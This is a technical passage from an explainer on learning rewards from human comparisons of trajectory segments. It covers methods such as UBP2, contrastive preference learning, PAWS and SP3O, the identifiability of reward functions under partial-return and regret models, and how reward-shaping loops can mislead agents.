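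Their agent learns a model of the environment's dynamics and uses it to imagine the results of different action sequences before acting. It scores each imagined sequence of $H$ steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( \mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \big) + \gamma^H \big( \mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \big)$$

where $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ the value expected after the last imagined step. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later value, mostly by how much an ensemble of networks disagrees. The weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

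For example, suppose a familiar plan has a predicted score of 5 and a total uncertainty bonus of 0.5, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted score of 4 and a bonus of 2. The agent tries the unfamiliar plan because its sum is 6, compared with 5.5 for the familiar one. If the result is bad, the labels and the new experience reduce the uncertainty, and the agent stops choosing that plan. When the budget of comparisons runs out, the agent stops planning and uses a policy it has been training in the meantime.

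Nabail and colleagues also choose pairs differently, favouring segments with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, because choosing by disagreement alone can select poor behaviour whose reward is uncertain. They rank candidates from the whole replay buffer instead of a small random batch.

They tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects such as doors, taps and drawers. A program compared the segments using the true reward. Success averaged over the whole of training was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net and 60.8% for RUNE, two earlier methods without a learned dynamics model. On this measure, a method that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same final level slowly. The full method did best on nine of the ten tasks, but its averages for hammering and for sweeping an object into a hole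 were only 29.9% and 36.4%.

The researchers then removed parts of the method:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| No value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| No dynamics uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The last version still plans with a learned model but does hardly better than Meta-Reward-Net, so most of the improvement comes from seeking out uncertainty and choosing pairs well. Using uncertainty about the reward in the planning itself adds almost nothing. On the door-opening task, the agent succeeded 84.5% of the time without it and 70.7% with it. The choice of pairs matters much more. In a separate test on the same task, the agent succeeded only 0.1% of the time when the pairs chosen were those closest to 50–50.

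Nabail and colleagues also prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over many runs. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate, and uses a different kind of statistical model from the networks in the experiments.

Some recent methods use *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains the agent only on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. This is useful when trying things out is slow or dangerous. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the idea of exploration to such a dataset. Compared with four other methods on Meta-World tasks, it scored highest for picking objects from a bin (93.3, with the next best at 84.7) and for disassembly (26.6, with the next best at 8.4). On the basketball task it scored 61.4, while the best method scored 82.7.

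### Learning a policy without a reward

All the methods so far use comparisons to learn a reward and then use reinforcement learning to maximise it. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, skip both the reward and the reinforcement learning. They start from the regret model, in which people prefer the segment whose actions have the higher total advantage under the optimal policy. Writing $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the rejected one, with a discount within the segment, the model is

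$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \text{logistic}\Big( \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^-, a_t^-) \Big)$$

One option is to fit a network to these advantages and have the agent take the action with the highest advantage. But the network's outputs may not be the optimal advantage function for any reward, and it is hard to make the network learn only functions that are.

The way round this is to give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, with weight $\alpha$, as part of its goal. The best policy then doesn't always take the best action. It chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's expected return:

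$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

With the bonus included, the value of the state is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}$, so the denominator equals $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Since the advantage is $Q^* - V^*$, this gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\text{and so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The advantage of an action is therefore just the logarithm of its probability, times a constant. Putting this into the regret model, and replacing the unknown optimal policy with the policy $\pi$ that we want to train, gives the loss

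$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum \log \text{logistic}\Big( \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^-|s_t^-) \Big)$$

where the outer sum covers all the comparisons.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, there is no discount, and each segment has two steps. The policy gives each action in the preferred segment a probability of 0.5 and each action in the rejected one a probability of 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.25 and 0.0625, so the predicted chance that people choose the preferred segment is 0.25 / 0.3125, or 80%. Training adjusts the policy to raise this number, much as in training a classifier. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, which also fixes the constant that comparisons normally leave undetermined.

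Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model, this method finds the optimal policy. With limited data, the loss can improve even when the policy becomes less likely to do what people preferred. If the policy in the example lowers the probability of the preferred actions to 0.4 and of the rejected ones to 0.1, the predicted chance rises to 94%. The remaining probability can go to actions that don't appear in any segment and whose results are unknown. Hejna and colleagues therefore also give versions of the loss that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

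In the experiments, Meta-World policies were first trained to imitate recorded behaviour from camera images, then fine-tuned on comparisons. The method performed as well as earlier ones that use reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

### Weighting whole segments

The PAWS method of Taranovic and colleagues keeps a separate network for the advantage but doesn't need conventional reinforcement learning either. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving every action in a segment $\tau$ the weight

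$$w(\tau) \propto e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the segment's total advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, actions in a segment that totals −1 count about 7.4 times as much as actions in one that totals −3. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the best few segments, while a larger one spreads it out until the method is close to plain imitation. Because the policy only ever imitates recorded actions, it has less opportunity to drift into situations that the labels don't cover, as the Pong agent did.

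Taranovic and colleagues choose how many segments should effectively contribute, rather than setting $\lambda$ by hand. They measure this effective number as $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, so four equally weighted segments count as 4, while four with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6. With 500 comparisons, the policy did best when the effective number was 10% of the data. With 50 comparisons, a larger share worked better because 10% would have left too few examples to imitate.

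They compared PAWS with other offline methods on ten Meta-World tasks:

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without comparisons | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning on a fitted advantage (P-IQL) | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did worse than training without the comparisons, and no method beat imitation by more than about 5 percentage points. The differences became large only with 500 comparisons. PAWS also had the highest return on all four walking and running tasks, with both 50 and 500 comparisons.

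The labels in these tests came from a program that preferred the segment whose actions were more likely under an expert policy. By the derivation above, this is the same as judging by advantage, so the simulated labeller behaved exactly as PAWS and contrastive preference learning assume. Taranovic and colleagues also reported each method's peak success during training, which a user can't identify without a measure of success. This 78% isn't comparable with UBP2's 76%, which is an average over training, on a different set of tasks, for an agent that collects its own experience.

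In a more realistic test, ten people each compared 50 pairs on two of the tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On the door-opening task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer, 74% for imitation and 56% for contrastive preference learning. On the button-pressing task, PAWS reached 57% and the Preference Transformer 55%, a difference too small to show which is better.

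### Asking again after every update

In SP3O, Assmus and colleagues do without a reward, an advantage network or a value function. The agent carries out its current policy, a program cuts the runs into segments, and labellers compare random pairs of them. Several people answer the same question, and the split between them gives an estimate $D$ of how much better the first segment is. If 44 of 50 prefer it, for instance, then

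$$D = \log \frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. A single answer wouldn't be enough, since a split of 100% to 0% gives an infinite difference.

The policy then changes to increase an estimate of its own improvement. For one pair, this estimate is

$$D \cdot \prod_{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^1_k|s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k|s^1_k)} \cdot \prod_{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k|s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k|s^2_k)}$$

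where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the segments and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy before the latest adjustment. If $D$ is positive, making the actions in the first segment more likely increases the estimate. If $D$ is negative, making them less likely does. The ratios correct for the fact that an older policy produced the data, and the method limits their size so that one batch of answers can't change the policy too much. After several such adjustments, the agent produces new segments and the labellers start again.

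Assmus and colleagues prove that comparing segments gives the same direction of improvement as comparing whole runs when the new policy is still close to the one that produced the segments and labellers correctly judge what the current policy will achieve after a segment ends. This is because the labellers' judgements then account for the rest of the run.

SP3O was compared with three methods that learn from comparisons of whole runs, on the simulated Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer robots. With the longest runs, SP3O had the best final policy on all three robots for at least one segment length. Its advantage tended to grow with the length of the run. SP3O was also tested on training GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments and a toxicity classifier as the labeller. It did better than one rival method and about as well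 as another.

SP3O needs a very large number of answers. In the robot tests, the segment pairs for each update contained as many time steps as 45 pairs of whole runs. If a run has 1,000 steps and a segment has 20, that is 2,250 segment pairs per update. With 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, SP3O would use 11.25 million answers to train one robot. At three seconds per answer, people would need more than 9,000 hours. In the tests, a program simulated the answers using what actually happened in the rest of the run, which no human labeller could know. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method only suits cases where feedback is easy to get.

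### What a separate reward is useful for

Christiano's robots needed only 700 answers because the reward network could score millions of steps that nobody had compared. SP3O has no model that can do this, so it needs new answers whenever the policy has changed too much for the old ones. Assmus and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's answers, but they note that it could have similar problems to a reward model. Contrastive preference learning doesn't need new answers during training, but its loss only covers segments that people have compared. PEBBLE's relabelling and UBP2's planning both require a function that can score any step the agent takes or simulates.

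A learned reward can also remain useful after the environment changes. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a treasure and someone then moves a wall. A reward for reaching the treasure still describes the goal, so the robot can train again without asking people for more comparisons. A policy only contains the moves that were best before the wall moved. Hejna and colleagues prove that the policy they learn is always optimal for some reward function, but many reward functions have the same optimal policy on one map and different ones on another, so we can't tell from the policy which reward function people had in mind.

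These benefits depend on the learned reward being right in situations that labellers haven't seen. Reusing the faulty Pong reward to train a new agent would have given that agent no more incentive to score than the first one had.

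## When segment comparisons settle the value of whole trajectories

In the three-state example, the answers to two questions about two-step segments were enough to rank all 59,049 ten-step trajectories. That calculation relied on four conditions:

- The value of a trajectory is the sum of a fixed reward for each step.
- Labellers compare segments by that same sum.
- The segments cover every kind of step that the trajectories contain.
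- The answers show how large the rewards are relative to each other, as well as their order.

The Pong agent never learned to score because its early clips hardly ever showed a scored point. Problems with the relative size of rewards are easier to overlook than such gaps in coverage. Even if labellers judge by partial return, never make a mistake and compare every possible pair of segments as often as we like, the learned reward can still favour the wrong trajectory.

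### A detour that no segment shows in full

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves this with a small map. From a junction, an agent can exit the task directly in one step or take a two-step detour through a neighbouring square. The direct exit has a reward of −2 and every other step −0.5, so the detour is better, with a total of −1. Labellers compare one-step segments. They prefer any other step to the direct exit and call any two other steps equal.

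If the reward for an ordinary step is −1.5 instead, labellers give exactly the same answers, because −1.5 is still better than −2. But the detour now totals −3, so the direct exit is better. We can't tell which of the two reward functions the labellers have in mind, however many answers we collect, and the agent may learn to take the wrong way out.

Longer segments don't solve the problem if the detour is longer too. For segments of $n$ steps, the paper's rule is to make the detour $n+1$ steps long, so that no segment can show all of it. The direct exit gets a negative reward $r_{\text{fail}}$, and every other step gets

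$$c + \frac{r_{\text{fail}}}{n+1}$$

The whole detour then totals $r_{\text{fail}} + (n+1)c$, which is better than the direct exit if $c$ is positive and worse if $c$ is negative. But labellers see at most $n$ steps of the detour, and they prefer those to the direct exit as long as

$$c > \frac{r_{\text{fail}}}{n(n+1)}$$

The right-hand side is negative, so $c$ can go from slightly positive to slightly negative without changing any answer. Ordinary steps must also have a negative reward in both cases. For example, with two-step segments and an exit worth −3, labellers give the same answers whether ordinary steps are worth −0.75 or −1.25. The three-step detour totals −2.25 in the first case and −3.75 in the second. The paper gives the limit on a negative $c$ as $c \times n < r_{\text{fail}}$, which looks like a misprint because it would rule out both of these examples.

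The longer the routes are relative to the segments, the more often this matters. With 20-step segments, a 21-step detour and an exit worth −21, the answers are misleading only if an ordinary step is worth between −1.05 and −1. If the detour takes 100 steps, that range widens to between −1.05 and −0.21. In Christiano's robot tasks, segments had 15 to 60 steps, and a whole run can last 1,000.

### What labellers' mistakes reveal

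As in the three-state example, labellers who sometimes make mistakes can provide more information than labellers who never do. If their errors follow the logistic curve, they prefer an ordinary step to the direct exit 82% of the time when the step is worth −0.5, and 62% of the time when it is worth −1.5. Labellers who never make mistakes would prefer the ordinary step every time in both cases, so their choices could not distinguish the two values.

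Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If labellers can compare segments of any length, noisy answers leave less doubt about the reward function than perfect ones. The result requires unlimited answers to every question, so that the exact percentages are known, and it depends on the kind of noise. Labellers who always know which segment is better but press the wrong key 5% of the time would choose the ordinary step 95% of the time in both cases, and we would learn only the order of the segments.

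Real disagreement can also have causes unrelated to reward. A 62% split may mean that two segments are close in value, or that one of them was hard to see. The fit treats both as evidence of a small difference in value.

### The undetermined constant

Even exact percentages determine the rewards only up to a constant added to every step. The 82% split shows that an ordinary step is worth 1.5 more than the direct exit, but the rewards could be −0.5 and −2, or −2 and −3.5. The two-step detour is better under the first pair, with a total of −1 against −2 for the direct exit, but worse under the second, with −4 against −3.5.

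Comparisons between equally long segments leave a constant reward offset per step undetermined, because it adds the same amount to both segments and cancels out. It doesn't cancel when whole trajectories differ in length. An offset of 0.1 per step adds 20 to a 200-step trajectory and 10 to a 100-step one, which raises the longer trajectory by 10 relative to the shorter one.

On the nine-square floor, each ordinary move has a reward of −1 and the move onto the charger has a reward of 10, so the shortest route from A1 has a return of 7. Suppose the fitted reward gets every difference between steps right but adds 2 to each step. An ordinary move is then worth 1 and the move onto the charger 12. The shortest route has a return of 15, but a robot that drives back and forth for 100 moves collects 100. The learned reward therefore favours avoiding the charger for as long as possible. An offset below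 1 would have done no harm here, because ordinary moves would still have had a negative reward.

A negative offset makes the agent end the run as soon as it can, even by failing. Suppose a van in the delivery task is ten moves from its destination along ordinary road, and there is a sheep on the next square. Driving to the destination earns 41, and hitting the sheep earns −50. If the learned reward is 11 too low at every step, the drive totals −69 and hitting the sheep totals −61, so the agent prefers to hit the sheep. The same undetermined constant spoiled the first rewards learned under partial return in the delivery study.

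The offset is harmless if every run has the same length, as in Christiano's experiments. A robot that reaches its charger early has to wait there until time runs out, and labellers can compare waiting at the charger with driving around. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often make all runs equally long. But the offset is still arbitrary, and it matters if someone reuses the learned reward in a task that can end early. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero, which fixes the offset by convention without showing whether one more step is worth taking.

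Comparing segments of different lengths can determine the constant if labellers judge by partial return. In the detour example, they could compare the direct exit with the whole two-step detour. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty segment, in which nothing happens, which would require a person to decide whether a clip is better than no clip.

These questions work less well if labellers imagine what happens after a segment ends. Marklund and Van Roy also allow segments of different lengths, but the constant their method recovers depends on the future the labeller imagines. A step that is better than the average in that future can get a positive reward, which could lead the agent to prolong a task that can end early.

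### Gambles and discounting

Chance creates another problem, even when labellers never make mistakes. In a second example from the paper, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, labellers who judge by partial return prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so their comparisons can't show which action is better. Longer segments don't help, because nothing else happens after the gamble.

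Mistakes that follow the logistic model would reveal the difference in theory, but they may be too rare in practice. Labellers would prefer the safe result to a win worth 11 about once in 60,000 answers, and to a win worth 9 about once in 8,100. Mistakes are more common if all the rewards are ten times smaller, so that the loss is worth −1 and the win 1.1 or 0.9. Labellers would then choose a win worth 1.1 over the safe result 75% of the time, and the safe result over the loss 73% of the time. Reliably telling 75% from 73% would take about 4,000 answers to each question.

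It would be easier to ask about the gamble directly. Economists call a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities a lottery. If a person prefers an even chance of winning or losing to the safe result, we know which action is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons between lotteries determine the reward function closely enough to find the best policy, even if people answer without any noise. But a labeller who only watches clips doesn't see what else could have happened.

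One-step segments also leave the discount factor undetermined. Suppose an agent can earn 1 now or 2 three steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth 1.46 now, so the agent should wait. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 0.25, so the agent should take the 1. A labeller who compares single steps prefers the 2 in both cases, because the first step of a segment is not discounted. The same applies when a language model's complete answer counts as one step.

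With two-step segments, a labeller can compare earning 1 and then 0 with earning 0 and then 1. The discounted returns differ by $1 - \gamma$, so 62% of labellers would prefer the earlier reward if $\gamma = 0.5$, and 52% if $\gamma = 0.9$. We can infer $\gamma$ from these preferences only if labellers discount within a clip, and over a second or two they may not.

### Why regret determines the best policy

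*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The learned reward function may still differ from the true one. The examples above show that partial return isn't identifiable in general, and the paper proves that regret is.

Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have a regret of 0, so labellers who judge by regret rank these segments above all others. A reward function that perfectly fits unlimited answers from these labellers must reproduce their ranking, so it puts the same segments at the top. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it appears in that state in one of these top segments. The true and learned reward functions therefore agree on which actions are optimal in each state, and so on which policies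 are optimal.

In the detour example, a labeller who judges by regret gives different answers on the two maps. If ordinary steps are worth −0.5, the first step of the detour has a regret of 0 and the direct exit has a regret of 1. If they are worth −1.5, the regrets are swapped. One comparison of single steps is enough to tell the maps apart, even though neither segment shows where the detour leads, because the labeller has already taken that into account.

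The proof doesn't need the logistic curve, or any mistakes at all. It only requires that labellers choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and split evenly when regret is equal. Its other assumptions are much stronger:

- Labellers judge by the true regret, so they know how the environment works and which actions are optimal.
- They compare every possible pair of segments of the chosen length, infinitely many times.
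- The fit can choose any reward function and discount factor, calculates regret exactly for each, and finds the best match.

None of this holds exactly with an imperfect network and 700 answers. The conclusion also depends mostly on the first assumption, because a labeller who can calculate regret already knows the best action in every state and only conveys that knowledge through the comparisons.

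### What different comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues assume an unlimited amount of a given type of data and work out every change to the reward function that would leave the data the same. They then check whether those changes matter for the reward's intended use.

One such change is *potential shaping*. We choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with 0 for states where the task has ended, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

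$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When we add up the terms over a whole trajectory, those for the states in the middle cancel and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If $\Phi$ is the same in every starting state, every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

On the nine-square floor, let $\Phi$ be the total reward for taking the shortest route from each square to the charger. After shaping, every step towards the charger, including the last, has a reward of 0, and every step away has a reward of −2. The total for the shortest route from A1 falls from 7 to 0, and the total for going up, coming back and then taking the shortest route falls from 5 to −2. Both fall by 7, so someone who compares whole runs from A1 gives the same answers as before. Shaping does change the answers of someone who compares single steps, because moving from A1 to A2 and moving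 back are equally good under the original reward, but the first is better by 2 after shaping.

The table shows Skalse and colleagues' results for four types of comparison, assuming that people judge by return and that we know the discount factor and, if answers are noisy, the amount of noise.

| What people compare | What unlimited answers leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with logistic noise | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
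| Whole trajectories, with logistic noise | Potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
| Segments of any length, without noise | Rewards for steps that can't happen, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything about single steps except their order and sign |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without noise | Potential shaping, the scale of the rewards, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |

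Noisy comparisons of segments therefore determine more of the reward function than noisy comparisons of whole trajectories. This doesn't contradict the counterexamples with partial return, because in those only segments of equal length can be compared. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such length limits to future work.

The extra information doesn't change which policy is best in the environment where we collected the answers, because potential shaping never affects that. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are therefore enough to identify the best policy there. Without noise, we learn only the order of whole trajectories, which may not be enough if chance plays a part, as in the gamble.

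The extra information can matter when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that if data depends only on the expected return of each action, we may learn almost nothing from it about the right rewards after the environment's transition probabilities change. Regret is calculated from expected returns, so comparisons based on regret have the same weakness.

Take the gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. A reward function in which winning earns 1 and losing earns 0 gives the same average of 0.5, so labellers who judge by regret would answer the same way under both. Now suppose the chance of winning drops to 10%. The true average is −7.9, but the other reward function gives 0.1, so an agent trained on it would still take the gamble. Noisy comparisons based on partial return could have told the two reward functions apart, because labellers would have been comparing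 the win and the loss themselves. (The example needs a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. Skalse and colleagues' result does too.)

### Feedback on whole trajectories

If people judge whole runs, nothing happens after the clip ends, and even a long detour fits inside it. We still need to know how many judgements it takes to work out which steps were good. Theorists usually answer this by adding up how far the agent falls short of the best policy over all its runs. They also call this sum "regret", but it differs from the regret of a segment, so we call it "total shortfall" here.

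Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) assume in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that the learner receives one numerical score per run, equal to the sum of the rewards in that run. The learner counts how often each action was taken in each state and uses least squares to find the rewards that best fit the scores. In the three-state example, a run of ten visits to a that scores 0 shows that $r(a) = 0$. A run of five visits to a and five to b that scores 5 then shows that $r(b) = 1$. Because the scores are absolute, they leave no undetermined constant in this example.

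For $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, Efroni and colleagues prove that the total shortfall after $K$ runs is at most about

$$SAH\sqrt{K}$$

if the agent knows how the environment works. The average shortfall per run therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. On a nine-square floor with four actions, ten-step runs and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 1 after about 130,000 scored runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent also has to learn how the environment works, their bound for a practical algorithm rises to about 420 million runs. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may learn much faster.

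In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study an even simpler label, which records only whether a trajectory was good or bad. They model the probability of a "good" label as a logistic function of a score based on known features of the trajectory. The score doesn't have to be a sum over steps.

Because the aim is to maximise the chance of a good label, the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose an agent has one choice left, between a safe action that adds 0 to its score and a gamble that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. If its score is −3, playing safe gives a 5% chance of a good label and gambling gives 25%. If its score is 3, playing safe gives 95% and gambling gives 75%. The agent should gamble when behind and play safe when ahead, even if it is in the same state both times.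 A reward for each state and action can't express this unless the state includes the score so far.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that the total shortfall again grows only with the square root of the number of runs, but the other factors in their bound are very large, including the cube of the number of features. With a separate feature for every combination of square, action and time step, the nine-square floor needs 360 features for ten-step runs. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee is uninformative until the agent has completed more than $10^{17}$ runs. The algorithm may also be too slow to run. A faster version requires the score to be a sum over steps after all, and it assumes that the agent can explore every feature.

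*Dueling RL* (2021) studies preferences between trajectories, the kind of feedback that Akrour's experts gave. Chatterji and colleagues consider a single good-or-bad label weaker feedback than such a preference.

More recent work covers the range between single steps and whole runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, cut each run into $m$ equal segments and give each segment its own label. They assume that a step's reward is a weighted sum of known features, at most $r_{\max}$ in size. For good-or-bad labels, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall below about

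$$e^{H r_{\max}/2m}\; d\sqrt{Km}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Their own algorithm comes close to this limit when it knows how the environment works.

The exponential factor arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. If a run of 100 steps can earn up to 0.1 per step, its total can reach 10, and a run with that total gets a good label 99.995% of the time. A slightly worse run gets the same label almost as often, so the label does little to distinguish them. If the run is cut into five equal segments, each segment totals at most 2 and gets a good label at most 88% of the time, so small differences in reward have a larger effect on how often the label is good.

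The table applies the formula to these 100-step runs. Only the ratios between rows matter, since the other factors are the same in every row.

| Segments per run | Runs needed (relative) | Labels needed (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 590 |
| 5 | 37 | 180 |
| 10 | 27 | 270 |
| 20 | 33 | 660 |

By this formula, cutting a trajectory into ten segments requires the fewest runs, while cutting it into five requires the fewest labels. If labelling costs more than running the agent, it is therefore better to use fewer than ten segments.

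When people give numerical scores instead, the number of segments hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* found the same pattern for both kinds of label in environments with a limited number of states. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the cuts according to what happened in the run instead of using equal segments, but their analysis showed no substantial benefit.

These results apply to labels on single segments. In a comparison, the difference between the two segments' total rewards can become too large to be informative, so two long segments of similar quality may still be worth comparing. The theory also assumes that each label depends only on the rewards inside its segment. That assumption is less plausible for human labellers when segments are shorter, because they are left to guess at more of the run.

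## When expected future success is learned as reward

A learned reward can credit behaviour that earns no true reward itself but usually comes before behaviour that does. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this credit helped some of their robots slightly outperform those trained on the true reward. The simulated labeller compared segments only by the true reward within them, so the credit must have arisen because fitting the reward model spreads each label over a whole segment. Human labellers can add more of this credit by favouring segments that look promising, as the Enduro labellers did.

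Programmers often add rewards for progress on purpose, so that an agent can learn something before it first reaches the goal. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination. The cyclist learned to circle the destination at varying distances without ever arriving.

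Potential shaping avoids this problem because, without a discount, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. With state value as the potential, the robot on the nine-square floor gains 1 for moving from B2 to C2 and loses 1 for moving back. If it instead received the full value of each square it entered, it would gain 10 for entering C2 and 9 for returning to B2, so it could collect 19 every two moves for as long as it stayed off the charger.

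A reward learned from comparisons can resemble either of these, depending on how people judge segments and which pairs they see.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox and colleagues studied what the usual fitting method, which assumes that people judge by partial return, learns if they judge by regret instead. Both preference models add up one number per step, and the comparisons do not determine whether those numbers are rewards or advantages. If people judge by regret, the method therefore estimates the optimal advantages, and the agent then maximises their sum as if they were rewards.

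This does no harm if the estimate is exact. No action has a positive optimal advantage, so no trajectory can total more than 0. The agent reaches 0 by always taking a best action, and the optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward.

Potential shaping produces the same numbers if the potential is the optimal state value, as it did on the nine-square floor. Ng, Harada and Russell, who published the theory of potential shaping in 1999, singled out this potential as particularly desirable because it leaves little to learn. The best total from any state is 0, so the discount factor doesn't matter either, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would still act optimally.

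An agent with an exact advantage function doesn't need reinforcement learning. It can act *greedily*, taking the action with the highest advantage in each state.

Training on the advantage can still be faster than training on the true reward. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 randomly generated versions of the delivery task with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action from experience. It learned faster from both the optimal advantage and an advantage estimated from 100,000 error-free simulated comparisons than it did from the true reward. Always choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still. But the researchers tuned Q-learning's settings on ten of the estimated advantage functions, which may have made the comparison unfair to the true reward.

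### When loops pay

Estimated advantages are inexact, and comparisons of equally long segments cannot rule out a constant added to all of them. Suppose the fit adds 1.2 to every advantage on the nine-square floor, so that a step towards the charger is worth 1.2 instead of 0 and a step away is worth −0.8 instead of −2. Going back and forth then gains 0.4 every two moves, so an agent trained to maximise the total will avoid the charger. A greedy agent will still drive straight to it, because a step towards the charger is worth more than a step away in every square.

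If every loop has a negative total reward, an agent that maximises total reward will instead try to end the run, even when the best policy is to carry on forever.

Some evidence suggests that real human feedback can create loops in which an agent keeps collecting reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, who found that people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. They showed that an agent that treats such feedback as reward can learn to stay in states that earn no true reward.

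To test whether loops explain the failures, Knox and colleagues built 90 tiny grid worlds of at most ten squares and learned an advantage function 1,080 times, from between 10 and 1,000 simulated comparisons. Greedy agents and agents that maximised the total performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total of the most profitable loop predicted which agent would do better. If that total was positive, for example, the agent that maximised the total did worse in tasks that ought to end. The remaining two runs were near-optimal either way. (The paper's summary table lists the predicted winners the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation and looks like a slip.)

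Knox and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In 30 larger grid worlds, they compared segments of three steps and at first threw out any segment in which the run ended before the third step. Agents that maximised the total performed poorly. The researchers then kept those segments and filled the remaining time with steps spent in the end state, which have a reward of 0. This significantly improved performance at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. It made little difference to greedy agents. (The caption of the results chart has these two findings swapped.)

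The nine-square floor shows why the remedy works. In one segment, the robot moves from C2 onto the charger and then spends two steps there. In another, it makes the first three moves of a shortest route from A1. Both segments have a regret of 0, so a labeller who judges by regret rates them equal. If each good move were worth 1.2 and each step after the end were worth 0, the totals would be 1.2 and 3.6. The totals can be equal only if a good move is also worth 0.

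In the experiments, the extra steps moved the best action's estimated advantage closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the run often remains. Subtracting the highest estimated advantage in each state from those of all the actions there would remove the difference between the two kinds of agent, but they advise against it. It is justified only if people really judge by regret, and in that case acting greedily is simpler.

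All the labellers in these experiments were simulated, and they judged segments exactly by regret. The results are therefore a fair test of the effect of a wrong assumption in the fit, but a real labeller's judgements may not follow an advantage function that the fit could recover.

### A reward for standing on the stairs

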